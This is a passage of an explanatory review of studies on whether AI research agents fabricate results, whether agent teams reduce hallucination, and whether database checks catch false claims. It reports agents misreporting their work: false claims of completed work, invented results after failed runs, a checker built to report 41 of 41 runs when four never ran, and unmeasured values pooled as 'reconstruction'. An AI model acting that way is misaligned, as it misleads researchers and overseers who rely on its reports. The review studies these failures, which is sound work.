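The fullest evidence on whole papers comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Into the Unknown* (October 2026). They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems are computational, mostly in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, and none is biomedical.

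Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a direction to pursue and the conditions the follow-up had to meet, including that every number in the new paper trace to a log. The agent had to deliver the new paper, its code and its logs. It had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched it up to five times so that it could review and improve its own work. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent was a single model running in agent software, so the results don't directly measure fabrication by teams with assigned roles.

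GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times for integrity, completeness and the standard the scientist had set. An item passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. A paper passed on integrity only if every integrity item passed.

No paper passed on all three, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent had not completed work that the paper claimed. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

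| Model | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Text and code differ | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
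| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two versions from the same company, differ by 31 percentage points in the share of integrity items they passed. A fabrication rate therefore means little without a model name and a date.

The headline figure, that 84% of papers failed, is strict because a single failed item fails the whole paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the released gradings and counted 2,376 integrity items, about 18 per paper, of which 469 (20%) failed. If failures were independent, an agent that passed 90% of items would produce a paper that passed all 18 only 15% of the time, and an agent that passed 65% would almost never do so. The six zeros in the table are what we'd expect from agents that fail about a third of the items or more.

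Many of the failures are also not fabrication in the sense used here. For example, the judge flagged claims of 400 training rounds when the logs showed 320, and of ten repeats when the agent had run nine. It found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only two papers. The unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced, most of them misattributed, came from these same papers. The 68 papers with false claims of completed work, about half of the total, are the closest match to fabrication.

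### Can the judge be trusted?

GPT-6 Astra ranked first in a comparison that it also judged, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. However, the integrity pass rate depended on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The two judges agreed on 81% of integrity items, with a kappa of only 0.38.

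Running the same judge again does not reveal this problem, because each judge applies a stable standard that differs from the other's. On papers it graded more than once, the second judge gave the same verdict on at least 98% of items, and GPT-6 Astra did so on at least 93%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also compared the grading with the opinions of the scientists behind the problems, who read anonymised follow-ups to their own papers. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 expert assessments of whether a follow-up had met its goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists raised as reviewers, and the judge's verdicts on those matched the scientists' views 83% of the time. Agreement fell to 64% for criticisms of scientific quality and impact.

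The judge did well, but these results mostly concern research quality, not the integrity check. The comparison also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it tests whether the judge finds the faults that experts find, and a judge that faulted everything would also do well. Without a measured specificity for the integrity items, the correction formula can't be applied to the 114.

### A checker that reported 41 of 41

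Many faults survived even though every agent had several chances to review its own work. Lee, Kim and colleagues read the full run records of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58 of them they found lenient self-verification, in which the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, the agent cut the required work without permission.

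A check can work as written and still give a wrong result. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

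The same thing could easily happen in the quenorin study. If a reviewing agent builds its list of required analyses from the folder of output files, the analysis that excludes smokers will not be on the list, because it has no output file. The list has to come from the study plan, which was written before the analysis began.

The agents that ran longest were among the weakest, and a given agent was no more likely to pass integrity items on longer runs than on shorter ones.

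### Has fabrication become rarer?

MLR-Bench (May 2025) contains 201 machine learning research tasks, but the experiments covered only ten of them, with Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on synthesised or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues traced this to failed runs. When code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated plausible results and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests agents under pressure to finish a task, cites log analyses that found the same pattern in other systems.

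Chen and colleagues also had two model judges look for four kinds of hallucination in papers from two systems, and people then checked the evidence for each hallucination the judges flagged. In both systems, faked results appeared in more than half of the tasks, as did methods that the agent never implemented. The human check removes false alarms but cannot catch hallucinations that both judges missed, so the true rates may be higher.

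Ten expert reviewers also scored papers, and their scores differed from the judges' about as much as they differed from one another's. But the two judges' scores were far apart. For the same ten papers, the average overall score was 2.2 out of 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.7 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the judges differed on which of the two systems they rated higher. The judges also found more cases of fabrication than the human reviewers because they could read the code, while the reviewers worked mainly from the text and caught results that looked implausible.

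The eight out of ten in 2025 is hard to compare with the two papers out of 135 that had hard-coded results in 2026, because the tasks, agents and judges all differ. With only ten tasks, the 95% interval around 80% also runs from 44% to 97%. Even so, the crudest form of fabrication seems to be rarer in recent strong agents, though it has not disappeared. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) reports that 77% of Kimi Code's papers did not match the underlying files, and it includes a case in which the agent invented its experimental results.

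### Claims of completion on 97 tasks

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether agents say they have finished when they have not. It gave twelve models 97 scientific workflows with fixed data and a list of required outputs, such as tables, figures, code and a report. A run passed only if it met every requirement. The best two systems, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each completed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Average scores for partial progress were much higher, between 67.5 and 87.9 out of 100.

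Of the 849 Claude Code runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message containing words of completion, as did 90.1% of the 121 runs that passed. From these counts, about 750 runs ended with such a message, and only 109 of them (15%) had passed. The pass rate among all 970 runs was 12%, so an agent's claim to have finished is almost no evidence that its run passed.

This is weaker evidence of fabrication than it may appear, because Su, Feng and colleagues searched the messages for certain words, and many of the failed runs missed only one requirement. The team's company, Apodex, also makes one of the tested models, although that model finished well behind the leaders.

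### The evidence from the life sciences

Only ten of the 97 tasks in *FrontierChallenge* come from the life sciences. Kimi K3 had the highest pass rate on them, at 20%, or two tasks. In one published example from the benchmark, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound and must calculate migration rates, run statistical tests and write a report. This is real laboratory data analysis, but ten tasks are far too few to estimate how often agents misreport such work.

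The closest thing to an audit of whole biomedical reports is still the check of 102 Kosmos statements, which the system's developers ran themselves. It measured accuracy, so it doesn't separate invented results from honest mistakes. *OpenBioRQ* covers many more items and found a low overall rate of invented citations, but that is only one kind of fabrication. The rate also varied widely between models. More than 99% of the identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1.

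Clinical studies are more common, but they mostly test the advice that models give. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, a blinded evaluation on 50 clinical scenarios, found hallucinations in between 3.3% and 10.0% of responses. None of the responses reported a new analysis. The models included o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents on 100 research tasks, describes a possible case of fabrication in a meta-analysis of weight-gain trials. The agent, running MiniMax M3, could not get the figures from one source because its web tool reported that they were in images it could not read. The agent filled in the missing averages from fragments of text and an assumed baseline, labelled the step "reconstruction" and pooled the results. It reported a significant negative effect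 (p = 0.047) that was based partly on these unmeasured values. The paper classes this as a borderline case and describes invented results as rare in its tasks.

None of these studies audits biomedical papers by a team of agents, item by item, against the code and logs behind them.

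## Do debate, voting and review among agents reduce hallucination?

Collaboration among agents reduces hallucination for some models and increases it for others. In the most direct clinical test so far, teams usually scored better on the task than a single agent, but hallucination clearly rose in eight comparisons and clearly fell in four. One likely reason is that agents often make the same mistakes, and an agent is poor at catching an error it would have made itself.

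### The case for collaboration

Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in 2023, partly to reduce false statements. Several copies of a model criticised one another's reasoning, and the resulting answers were more factual than those of a single copy. The rationale is that agents that make unrelated mistakes will seldom make the same one, so the correct answer should win a vote, and that a critic may notice an error the writer missed.

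*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) describes later studies that disagree about whether debate helps. Some extended the idea to panels of medical specialists and reported better answers. Others found that debate did worse than simpler methods, or that much of its advantage came from sampling the model more often. Most of this work scored only the final answer, so it can't show whether the reasoning behind it was true.

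### What a vote gains when errors are shared

Suppose three agents each decide whether the earlier quenorin trial found longer survival. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and there is only one way to be wrong. The majority is false if at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

This is about half the error rate of one agent. With seven agents, the chance falls to 3.3%.

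Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, because they have the same training and may read the same misleading abstract. Suppose that in half of all cases, one shared draw decides what every agent answers, and in the other half the agents err independently. The chance of a false majority among three agents becomes

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.152

Seven agents lower the error rate only to 11.7%. Adding more agents cannot lower it below 10%, because in half of all cases the panel behaves like a single agent with a 20% error rate.

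Unanimous agreement is even more misleading. The table shows the chance that most agents give a false answer, and the chance that an answer is false when every agent agrees on it.

| Agents | False majority, independent errors | False majority, half of cases shared | False if unanimous, independent errors | False if unanimous, half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
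| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | under 0.01% | 16.5% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

In the last column, a unanimous answer from seven agents is weaker evidence than one from three. Large panels are rarely unanimous by chance, so a unanimous answer from seven agents is nearly always a shared case, and shared cases are wrong 20% of the time. Someone who assumed the agents were independent would trust that answer almost completely.

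The calculation overstates the risk of a false majority when there are many ways to be wrong, because independent errors are then less likely to agree. Three agents that each mistype a hazard ratio will probably give three different numbers. But if all three miscount time on the drug in the same way, they could all report the same wrong ratio, such as 0.81, and it would win the vote.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

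In the example with shared draws, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.5, which is close to what researchers measure between different models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they got right. No two models failed on exactly the same problems, which the paper reasonably treats as a reason to combine them, but by the calculation above, a vote among models this similar would still keep a large share of the errors.

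Models' errors overlap more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. These correlations reflect the size and direction of errors in predicted probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations based on whether answers are right or wrong.

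Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, replacing every agent with a better model lowers the error rate but makes the remaining errors harder to outvote.

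*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on a vote among 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, but the vote also gave the 14 weaker models an equal say. Nobody would have known for certain before the test which model was best.

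Choosing a verifier from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family resembled those of the larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family more closely than the two Qwen models' errors resembled each other. This was the opposite of the expected result. Replacing the original judge with the system whose errors overlapped least with the judge's improved accuracy by 10.0 points, while replacing it with the system whose errors overlapped most improved accuracy by 3.0 points. The study covered only six systems and two judges, so it suggests, but doesn't establish, that low error overlap is a good basis for choosing a verifier.

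*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the diversity among models from their responses to open-ended prompts. The measure helped predict which pairs of models would choose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, and using it to choose panels of models removed some wrong majority answers. The relationship between diversity and shared errors was modest, partly because the models were not very diverse.

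Mixing strong and weak models can also lower scores. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

None of these studies measured errors shared by agents doing biomedical research. To choose an independent verifier, a team could test candidate models on a sample of its own past claims with known answers and count how often each repeats the writing agent's mistakes.

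### Thirty-six clinical comparisons

Jang and colleagues published the most direct test of how collaboration affects hallucination in October 2026. They compared a single agent with three kinds of team. The first was a panel of three specialists and a moderator instructed to keep only conclusions that at least two specialists supported. The second was a debate in which three agents revised their answers over two rounds before an aggregator decided. In the third, which they call hierarchical, three agents proposed answers, three more read all the proposals and wrote improved ones, and an aggregator combined the results. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

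Each of the three tasks had 200 items. In the first, the system answered medical exam questions, and in the second, it answered questions about a patient's discharge notes. In the third, it found unsupported statements in a discharge summary and explained what was wrong with them. Jang and colleagues measured hallucination in the explanations, so a correct answer with a false justification counted against the system. A model judge, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into atomic claims and checked them against the supplied documents. For exam questions, the judge also searched 346,691 passages of medical reference text that the agents could not see.

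Testing three teams against a single agent, with four models on three tasks, gives 36 comparisons. The team did better on the task in 23 of them. Hallucination clearly fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24, the difference was too small to separate from chance. With 95% intervals, we'd expect chance alone to produce about two clear differences among 36, so most of the 12 are probably real.

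Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference. The table gives claim-level hallucination rates on the exam questions for the two models that Jang and colleagues tested with both numbers of agents.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
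| Debate | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Hierarchical | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

A single GPT-5.4-mini agent had a rate of 15.3%, compared with 29.7% for a single Llama agent. Changing the model therefore had a far larger effect than changing the topology or the number of agents. Across this task and the discharge notes, only one of the 12 differences between three and seven agents was clear.

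More accurate models generally hallucinated less, but this relationship disappeared when only the topology changed. A rise in accuracy after adding agents is therefore not evidence that hallucination has fallen. Adding agents can also change the type of hallucination. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the panel reduced the rate of claims contradicted by a reference from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the rate of claims that no reference could confirm or refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. Jang and colleagues call the second type "factual fabrication", although some of these claims may be true.

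The judge is a weak point, as its kappa with human annotators was between 0.44 and 0.55, depending on the type of hallucination. The two humans agreed with each other even less, at 0.41 to 0.44, so part of the difficulty is in the labels themselves. Random labelling errors would mostly hide differences between systems, but would not easily explain why all the clear decreases came from one model.

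The study's setup also limits how far its results apply to research teams. The agents could not run code or look anything up, so a critic could only reason about the text it was given. Jang and colleagues used fairly small models, one of them very small, with their reasoning modes switched off. Each result comes from a single run. The study also did not count omissions, which matters for the panel because a rule that drops a claim made by only one specialist can drop a correct claim.

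### The agent that reads the proposals

To find out where the effect comes from, Jang and colleagues saved the proposals from the hierarchical system and changed only the aggregator's model. With Llama in every role, references contradicted 14.8% of claims on the exam questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the aggregator for the same proposals, the rate fell to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama agents had not helped it avoid false claims.

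The reverse arrangement, in which a Llama aggregator read GPT-5.4-mini's proposals, also worked, with a rate of 3.1%. Hallucination stayed high only when both the proposers and the aggregator were weak. The aggregator mattered more on the harder task of finding unsupported statements. With the same Llama proposals, 36.3% of claims contradicted the source when Llama was the aggregator, compared with 32.0% for Qwen3-32B, 23.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 12.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

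In each of these teams, an agent reads text and decides what to keep. Jang and colleagues therefore tested how well each model corrects itself. They showed single agents the claims the judge had flagged in their answers and asked them to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini reduced contradicted claims by 53% and unverifiable ones by 33%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced them by 31% and 16%. Qwen3-32B reduced only contradicted claims, by 19%, and Llama showed no measurable improvement in either. On answers with other kinds of error, Llama also introduced new self-contradictions about twice as often as the other models.

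The four models ranked in the same order on self-correction as on how much they benefited from collaboration. This supports the explanation but does not establish it, because two rankings of four models would match by chance once in 24 times. Some of the improvement may also be an artefact. The models rewrote only answers that the judge had flagged, and a fresh attempt at those would probably have fewer flags even without feedback. A control group that rewrote the same answers without seeing the errors would have shown how large this effect was.

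Self-correction was also easier than most reviewers' work, because the judge told each model which claims were wrong, while a reviewer in a real team has to find them. If the quenorin draft gives the hazard ratio for death as 0.74, a capable writing agent can easily correct it once told that 0.74 is the hazard ratio for the tumour's return, but another agent that reads only the draft has no reason to suspect the number.

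### How teams arrive at a false consensus

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used MedAgentAudit to record what goes wrong during the discussion itself. They ran six published designs for medical agent teams on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three of text and three of medical images. They used four models for each kind of question, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which gave 14,400 cases. A separate auditing agent, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, checked each discussion at fixed points for ten types of failure but did not intervene.

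| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An observation has no support in the case | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | The assigned specialists do not suit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| Discussion | An agent repeats its first view without rechecking the evidence | 98.42% |
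| Discussion | Conflicting claims remain unresolved | 9.33% |
| Final decision | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Final decision | A specialist's role substitutes for evidence | 28.76% |
| Final decision | Agents agree on an answer for incompatible reasons | 5.48% |
| Final decision | The conclusion changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |

Some rates cover only the designs in which that failure could occur. For example, only some of the systems choose their own specialists. The 98.42% is also less alarming than it looks, because it counts every case in which any agent does this even once, and repeating a correct view does no direct harm. Still, it suggests that agents seldom re-examine the evidence when they hold another round of discussion.

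In one case about a pathology image, an agent chose the correct answer but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp. Later agents built on the imagined surgical scene, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. In a case about a brain scan, the agent in the radiology role saw enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the final synthesis followed two other agents that had read them as normal. In another team, three specialists relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes but all chose the same option, so a vote count would have recorded full agreement.

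Deference to a specialist's role, which Zhu and colleagues call authority bias, appeared in 35.30% of first-round syntheses, 63.23% of second-round ones and 68.75% of third-round ones. They conclude that it strengthens as discussion continues, but the increase could also arise because several of the designs stop as soon as the agents agree, which probably leaves mainly the difficult cases in later rounds. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same cases across all three rounds. The same problem affects the rise in agreement for incompatible reasons, from 3.39% to 69.79%.

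The auditor also makes mistakes. For each failure type, medical experts checked 20 instances it had flagged and 20 it had not. They rejected 48 of its 200 flags and found six failures it had missed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real failures found, averaged 0.845. For unsupported observations, it was only 0.743, which corresponds to about 13 correct flags out of 20. The 16.63% is therefore a rough estimate. It is also an average over very different material, and the figure for one set of radiology images was 36.14%.

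Zhu and colleagues compared the accuracy of teams and single models, with mixed results, but did not audit single models for the failures they found in teams. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether a single agent would have made fewer unsupported observations.

### Which topologies contain errors?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents and teams by type of error, using recorded runs from their study of agent designs. The aggregator in their panel only joined the outputs. The rates below are for general tasks such as financial analysis and web research.

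| Error | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | Not given |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | Not given |
| Misunderstanding between agents | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

An orchestrator or a debate caught some errors that a panel missed. The hybrid, in which agents reported to an orchestrator and also messaged each other, added many misunderstandings and made numerical errors more common. An analysis team that passes rounded figures back and forth could have the same problem.

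But fewer errors in the runs did not lead to many more completed tasks. Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, debates on 47.7%, teams with an orchestrator on 46.3%, hybrids on 45.2% and panels on 37.0%. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the teams, their measure of how errors multiply no longer predicted performance. Their most robust finding was that adding agents tends to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that teams in medicine often scored below strong single models.

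### Equal computing budgets

A team of agents usually generates far more text than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it does more reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning.

They begin with a mathematical argument. Let C be everything a single agent can read, and let M be the messages that a team derives from C. Then

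lowest possible error using C ≤ lowest possible error using M

Anyone who has C can write the same messages and apply whatever rule the team would use, so having C can never be worse than having only the messages. In the quenorin study, a reader with the trial paper can always do at least as well as a reader who has only the search agent's notes.

The inequality assumes an ideal reader, but language models use long texts imperfectly. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, so the argument does not apply to a team whose agents search different databases and find evidence the single agent never had.

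Tran and Kiela then tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B, on general knowledge questions that require combining several facts. The agents had no tools, and the study measured accuracy, not hallucination. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and two question sets.

| Thinking limit (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Panel with roles | Independent answers, judge picks one |
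|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead of every team. At 10,000, all but the sequential team had nearly caught up, so topology mattered little once computation was plentiful. Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens, because none of the systems could reason usefully within that limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, however, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 percentage points at every limit from 500 tokens upward. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer closed part of that gap. The limits for Gemini are also approximate, because its visible reasoning often stopped well short of them.

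The sequential team lost information at its handovers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, while the opposite happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team clearly beat the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. Messy hospital records resemble the second test at least as much as the first. Splitting the work among agents may still help when one agent can't find the relevant evidence in a long file, but nobody has shown that this reduces hallucination with the same amount of compute.

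### Favourable results from structure and filtering

The largest favourable result in a clinical setting comes from a system for choosing treatments after a stroke, which uses neither debate nor voting (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*). One agent summarises the patient's record, a second component leads the model through four diagnostic steps from clinical guidelines, and a third restricts the answer to four options. The share of cases with at least one hallucination, averaged over the models, fell from 33.6% with single models to 20.6% with the multi-agent system. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. With the best model, DeepSeek-R1, the system hallucinated in 10.9% of cases.

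This is a substantial improvement on real patient cases, and the full evaluation included more than 2,000 of them. But the single models answered in free text, without the guideline steps or fixed options, so the comparison tests all the parts together. When Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately, the short guideline steps raised treatment accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, the fixed options by 3.8, and the summary by 0.6. They did not report hallucination for each part. A single agent with the same guideline steps and options might achieve much of the reduction, and most research questions are not limited to four permitted answers.

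Some evidence also supports a final review of the output. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system running on Llama 4, in simulated conversations with patients. In more than 95% of the conversations, the agent assumed an answer that the patient had not given or made up the result of a test it had never requested. They counted these faults by hand, and both are fabrication in the strict sense.

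A further Llama 4 step then rewrote the agent's output and filtered out hallucinated content. Liu and colleagues report that their safeguards resolved 89.9% of hallucinations, but they compared all 1,516 hallucinations from the original system with those left in an improved version that also had better prompts and used tools more. Within any one version, the filter stopped 73% to 85% of hallucinations. The improved version correctly diagnosed 60.3% of simulated cases written from exam questions, compared with 51.4% for Llama 4 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also used more than ten times as many tokens.

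Even after filtering, hallucinations affected the diagnostic process in 77 of those 214 cases. Diagnoses in the affected cases were about as accurate as in the rest, so an evaluation that scored only the diagnosis would have missed the hallucinations.

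## Does checking claims against biomedical databases catch false ones?

Checking claims against a database catches many false statements that a model misses when it rereads its own work, but only where the database covers the subject. Agents that share a mistaken belief about quenorin are unlikely to correct each other, but checking a pharmacology database can reveal the error. How well this works depends on finding the right record, on what the record contains and on whether the verifier reads it correctly.

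### The checking loop

Most of these systems follow a similar loop. A model writes a draft, a second step splits it into atomic claims, and software queries a source about each claim. A verifier, usually another call to a language model, compares the claim with the retrieved evidence and labels it, for example as supported or refuted. The model then revises the draft to fit the labels.

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied this loop to gene-set analysis. Experiments often yield a list of genes that became more active together, and researchers want to know what the genes have in common. GeneAgent proposes a name for the shared biological process and writes a few paragraphs about what the genes do. It ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old.

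One of its claims is that the genes ERBB2, ERBB4, FGFR2, FGFR4, HRAS and KRAS are involved in signalling by receptor tyrosine kinases (RTKs), which are proteins on the cell surface that receive growth signals. The first four genes encode RTKs, while HRAS and KRAS encode proteins that pass the signal on inside the cell.

GeneAgent derives this claim from the process name that GPT-4 proposed. It extracts the six gene symbols and sends them to a database service, which for a process name is usually g:Profiler or Enrichr. Either service returns the five functions or pathways that best fit the list. The verifier compares these with "RTK signalling" and writes a report with a verdict. If the evidence goes against the name, GeneAgent can change both the name and the paragraphs that explain it. It then checks the statements about individual genes, mostly against databases that describe single genes,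 and writes the final version.

The verdict depends on the exact wording of the claim. All six genes are involved in RTK signalling, but a claim that all six encode receptors would be false.

### GeneAgent's results

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names. The agent could access 18 databases through four services. Some of the test sets came from those databases, so the researchers masked the relevant ones to keep the agent from checking a gene set against its own source. For sets from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, they removed g:Profiler, which would have returned the right answer directly. For sets from the MSigDB database, they removed the MSigDB collection.

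GeneAgent made 15,903 claims. Its verifier marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no explicit decision on the other 7%. The claims without full support came from 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of these. A revision might not correct an error, so the quality of the final gene-set names is better evidence. The table shows how similar in meaning these names were to the known names, as scored by a biomedical text model that gives identical names a 1.

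| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST (protein systems in human cancers) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average score across all the sets rose by about 0.02, which is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between sets. The improvement was clearer among the highest-scoring names. Exact matches rose from 3 to 15, and names scoring above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170.

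When GPT-4 received GeneAgent's verification reports as background, 80.7% of the terms it proposed for the MSigDB sets matched significant terms from g:Profiler, compared with 56.0% without any background. However, the mask for these sets did not block the verifier from using g:Profiler, so the reports could already contain the terms that counted as correct.

Two experts reviewed a sample of the verifier's decisions, covering 132 claims from ten gene sets, and judged 122 (92%) correct, according to an announcement by NIH (2025), the US medical research agency where the team works. But they judged each decision against the evidence in the verifier's own report, so the 92% measures how well GPT-4 read what it had retrieved, not whether the database was suitable for checking the claim.

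The 92% also doesn't show what share of false claims the verifier caught. It refuted 28 of the 132 claims. If all ten faulty decisions were false claims marked as supported, it missed ten of 38 false claims, or about a quarter. If none were, it missed none in this sample.

### Evidence or a second attempt?

A checking loop makes a model reread its draft, which might help even without a database. VeriSim, a simulated patient for testing medical chatbots, offers a way to estimate the effect of rereading separately from the effect of the database. The patient has a fixed medical record but may forget dates, ramble or panic. A model that plays a confused patient may also invent symptoms, which would make the test unfair to the chatbot.

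*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of its system across 2,100 conversations, with Llama-3.1-70B as both patient and verifier. The hallucination rate was 24.2% with no check, 17.8% with a check that relied on a prompt alone, and 6.7% with the full system, which looked up each claim in a medical vocabulary. The prompt-only check accounted for a little over a third of the total reduction, and the evidence from the vocabulary accounted for the rest.

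The vocabulary is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links more than 200 medical terminologies. It helps the verifier recognise that a patient who mentions a "blood pressure pill" may mean metoprolol. For each claim, software retrieves the five closest UMLS entries, along with details such as a drug's class or the part of the body a symptom affects. The verifier also receives the patient's full record. The drop from 17.8% to 6.7% therefore comes from the UMLS information and the record together, and might have been much smaller with the vocabulary alone.

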